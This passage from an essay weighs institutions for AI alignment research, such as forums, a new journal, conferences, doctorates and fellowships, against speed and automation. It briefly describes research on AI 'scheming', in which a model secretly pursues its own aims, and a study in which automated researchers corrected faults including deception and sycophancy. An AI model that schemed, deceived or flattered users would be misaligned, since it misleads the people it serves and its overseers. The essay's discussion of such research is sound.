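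The organisers said early on that they did not plan to accept replications of experiments, because they wanted a narrow, theoretical scope at first. This is a weakness in a field where Navaie, in a small pilot, found no paper that cited an independent replication. Under the September rules, the organisers partly make up for it by welcoming refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees.

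### Why an earlier group chose a forum

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum chose an online forum over a conference or journal. They wrote in their launch statement that two decades earlier they might have invested in one of those, but they thought an online forum would allow much faster and more comprehensive peer review and would help the field form standards and methods. The site officially opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced a smaller forum on the mathematics of agents, according to the EA Forum.

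Both groups therefore took the institution-first view, expecting a venue to help produce agreement, but they disagreed about which kind. By the time the AI Alignment Forum was three years old, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments there, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. That is an average of between four and five comments per post, which doesn't show how many posts an expert read.

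*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal posted on the forum in January 2021, argued that the only real peer review of alignment work happened in private documents, where other readers could not see it. Some commenters doubted that a journal would do better. One, who had published in physics, said the only useful thing a peer reviewer had ever done for them was point out a typo in an equation. In a later discussion of a similar idea, a reader feared that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention, and wanted donors to pay for reviews on the existing forum instead.

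The forum could adopt paid review quite easily, but it is hard for outsiders to join, a problem a journal might avoid. Transformer reported that new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. A statistician with a relevant theorem can submit it to a journal without knowing anyone there.

### Four answers to the question

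The Alignment Journal's founders and the 2021 proposal both call for separate institutions now. They argue that the field's concepts are distinct enough that outside referees cannot judge its work properly, so it needs its own referees. Neither argument relies on the field's ideas being mature. The proposal's author even opposed writing a textbook, because each approach to alignment starts from different fundamentals.

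The main difficulty is that a new journal has no prestige, so a young researcher who publishes there may gain little when applying for jobs. The 2021 proposal and the current journal both allow expanded versions of conference papers, which lets authors keep the conference's prestige. But this helps least with papers that conferences reject, which are the main reason to have the journal.

A second view is that the field should wait. In the 2021 discussion, a commenter called Ryan thought a journal would be "fairly bad at the moment" but might be worth starting in one and a half to three years. He suggested three signs that the time had come: conferences were rejecting many excellent safety papers, leading universities had enough sympathetic professors, or somebody was about to start a worse journal. More than five years later, researchers write far more safety papers, but it is still unclear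 whether conferences reject many of the good ones.

Ryan, though, was waiting for prestige, not for ideas to settle. The ACM's council came closer to waiting for ideas to settle when it opposed licensing software engineers. That precedent is less persuasive for a journal, because editors can rewrite its scope rules the next year, while a licensing law restricts people's work until legislators change it. AI safety might also wait forever for its ideas to settle if machine learning researchers keep absorbing its most successful methods, as they did with RLHF.

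Others would keep AI safety inside machine learning. Another commenter in 2021 warned that a separate journal could isolate the field further and would do little for academic careers. Conferences have since made more room for AI safety, and AAAI, a large AI conference, gave alignment papers their own timetable for its 2026 meeting. According to Transformer, specialists in language processing already complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Submitting to those venues would expose the newcomers to people who know the older work.

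This argument is strong when applied to experimental research, which machine learning reviewers can judge, but much weaker when applied to theory. Even Ryan, who preferred mainstream venues, conceded that papers on debate between AI systems, or on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, were very hard to publish. A theorist who has to add a benchmark result to please reviewers may end up studying a different problem.

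The fourth answer is to join with AI ethics in a wider field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would allow this, and Roytburg and Miller called for it in their study of co-authorship. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* warned that a narrowly technical approach could fail. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the computer scientist David Krueger gave a reason that even someone worried only about extinction could accept: companies spend too little on safety because it is expensive and benefits everyone, and better alignment methods do not solve that problem.

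People who worry most about extinction fear that a wider field would neglect it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) reports that the commentator Anton Leicht expects a popular movement to drop existential risk as it tries to address everyone's concerns. It also cites a poll in which the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Leicht was discussing political coalitions, but a department that hires according to student demand could have the same problem. To avoid this, researchers focused on extinction could share departments with the wider field but keep separate journals, since students benefit from variety more than referees do.

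### Insularity

Transformer made the broader case against separation in December 2025. It argued that a small and homogeneous community was driving much of the preparation for advanced AI, and that ideas were not getting enough scrutiny as a result. Its best example was a paper about research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compared this research with studies of ape language 50 years earlier, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. It noted that most claims about scheming came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon.

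In a 2023 forum post that Transformer quotes, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. A new journal that only gave the same people another place to publish would solve none of these problems.

The Alignment Journal's value will depend more on who reviews for it than on its name. The editors want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, partly by announcing papers under review and letting any researcher volunteer to review them. If most reviews still come from people who already post on the Alignment Forum, the journal will have added formality without much outside scrutiny. It will publish reviewers' names by default, so anyone could check who is reviewing after a year or two.

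### What pays off quickly enough

Many safety researchers have little patience for slow institutions because they expect, within years, AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects such AI within two years may feel that "we can't be standing around writing". Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. AAAI's 2026 alignment track took slightly longer, from the full-paper deadline on 1 August 2025 to final decisions on 8 November.

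Institutions differ enormously in how long they take to produce anything. For comparison, the autumn 2026 MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks, according to PulseAugur.

| Institution | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web forum | Hours or days | Comments, if anyone is interested |
| Journal review | 4 weeks at the Alignment Journal's proposed pace, plus revisions | Expert reports and a public summary |
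| Short fellowship | 10 weeks | A first project and a mentor's reference |
| Conference review | 14 weeks at AAAI | A publication that employers recognise |
| Doctorate | Up to 6 years | A researcher who can supervise others |
| New department | 15–20 years in materials science | A partly shared framework |

The last row combines the time a university takes to recognise a subject with the time researchers in the field take to agree on what they share. A university can recognise a subject quickly if there is money for it, as Stanford did when it renamed its metallurgy department a year after ARPA announced its first laboratories. Agreement among the researchers took much longer. The speed objection is therefore more serious for anyone who wants institutions to produce agreement than for someone who wants them to provide salaries and office space.

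Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive also weakens the objection. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive before a doctoral student starting today can graduate. Even if the student's work were useless until graduation, the donor should discount its value by only about half. In practice, doctoral students publish well before they finish, and Transformer notes that AI experiments are quick. The donor should still pay for fast institutions first, because a fellowship or a paid review is useful whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty.

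### Posts, doctorates and fellowships

Demand for training is growing much faster than the number of permanent posts is likely to grow. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who was about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia was "not hurting for students".

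Universities have mostly placed these people in existing departments. At least four of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors have university positions, in computer science, statistics, neuroscience and electrical engineering. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads a group at MIT with "alignment" in its name, but he is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Britain's public research funder opened a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI at two London universities in 2019 and one in safe AI systems at York in 2024. Both centres fit the Safety Conception better than the Catastrophic one.

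Researchers with posts in older departments can move to another subject if interest in AI safety fades. But these posts also make it harder for AI safety researchers to choose their successors, because colleagues in electrical engineering will vote on the next appointment. Low pay is a more immediate problem. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. Established academics leave too. Daniel Murfet, another senior editor, left a permanent post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne and now heads research at Timaeus, a safety organisation.

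### If machines do the research

Automation could make some of this training obsolete before it pays off. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working partly through a fellowship at Anthropic, let AI systems design their own methods and data for correcting ten faults in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the best methods significantly reduced the problem while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the AI systems had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

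Starting the systems with human researchers' ideas did not improve the results, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This is reasonable for the task they set, but people had already identified the ten failures and built the benchmarks that measured them. The experiment doesn't show that a machine could find a failure that nobody had identified, or could tell when a benchmark had stopped measuring the real danger.

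The result weakens the case for spending years training people to fix well-measured faults. The automated researchers are good at developing training methods judged by performance, which is the kind of work the Alignment Journal's editors mostly reject. This gives the journal's narrow scope a justification that its founders could not have cited in April. Automated researchers may soon be good at theory too, because software can check a formal proof as well as a benchmark score, but there is no such test for choosing which definition of a problem to adopt.

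More automation would also mean more papers to judge. A reader of *An Alignment Journal* warned that poor machine-written submissions would become easier to produce and harder to detect. The journal's founders replied that they could reject these by hand at first, but did not know how soon they would need automated tools. Another journal, *Mirror*, already publishes interpretability research that language models conduct and write entirely by themselves.

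AI can do some of the reviewing too. AAAI generated an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference, in under 24 hours and for less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, including detecting technical errors. The AI reviewers were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, which is the judgement the Alignment Journal most needs from the people it pays. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 to learn that kind of judgement is assuming that it will still be scarce in about 2032.
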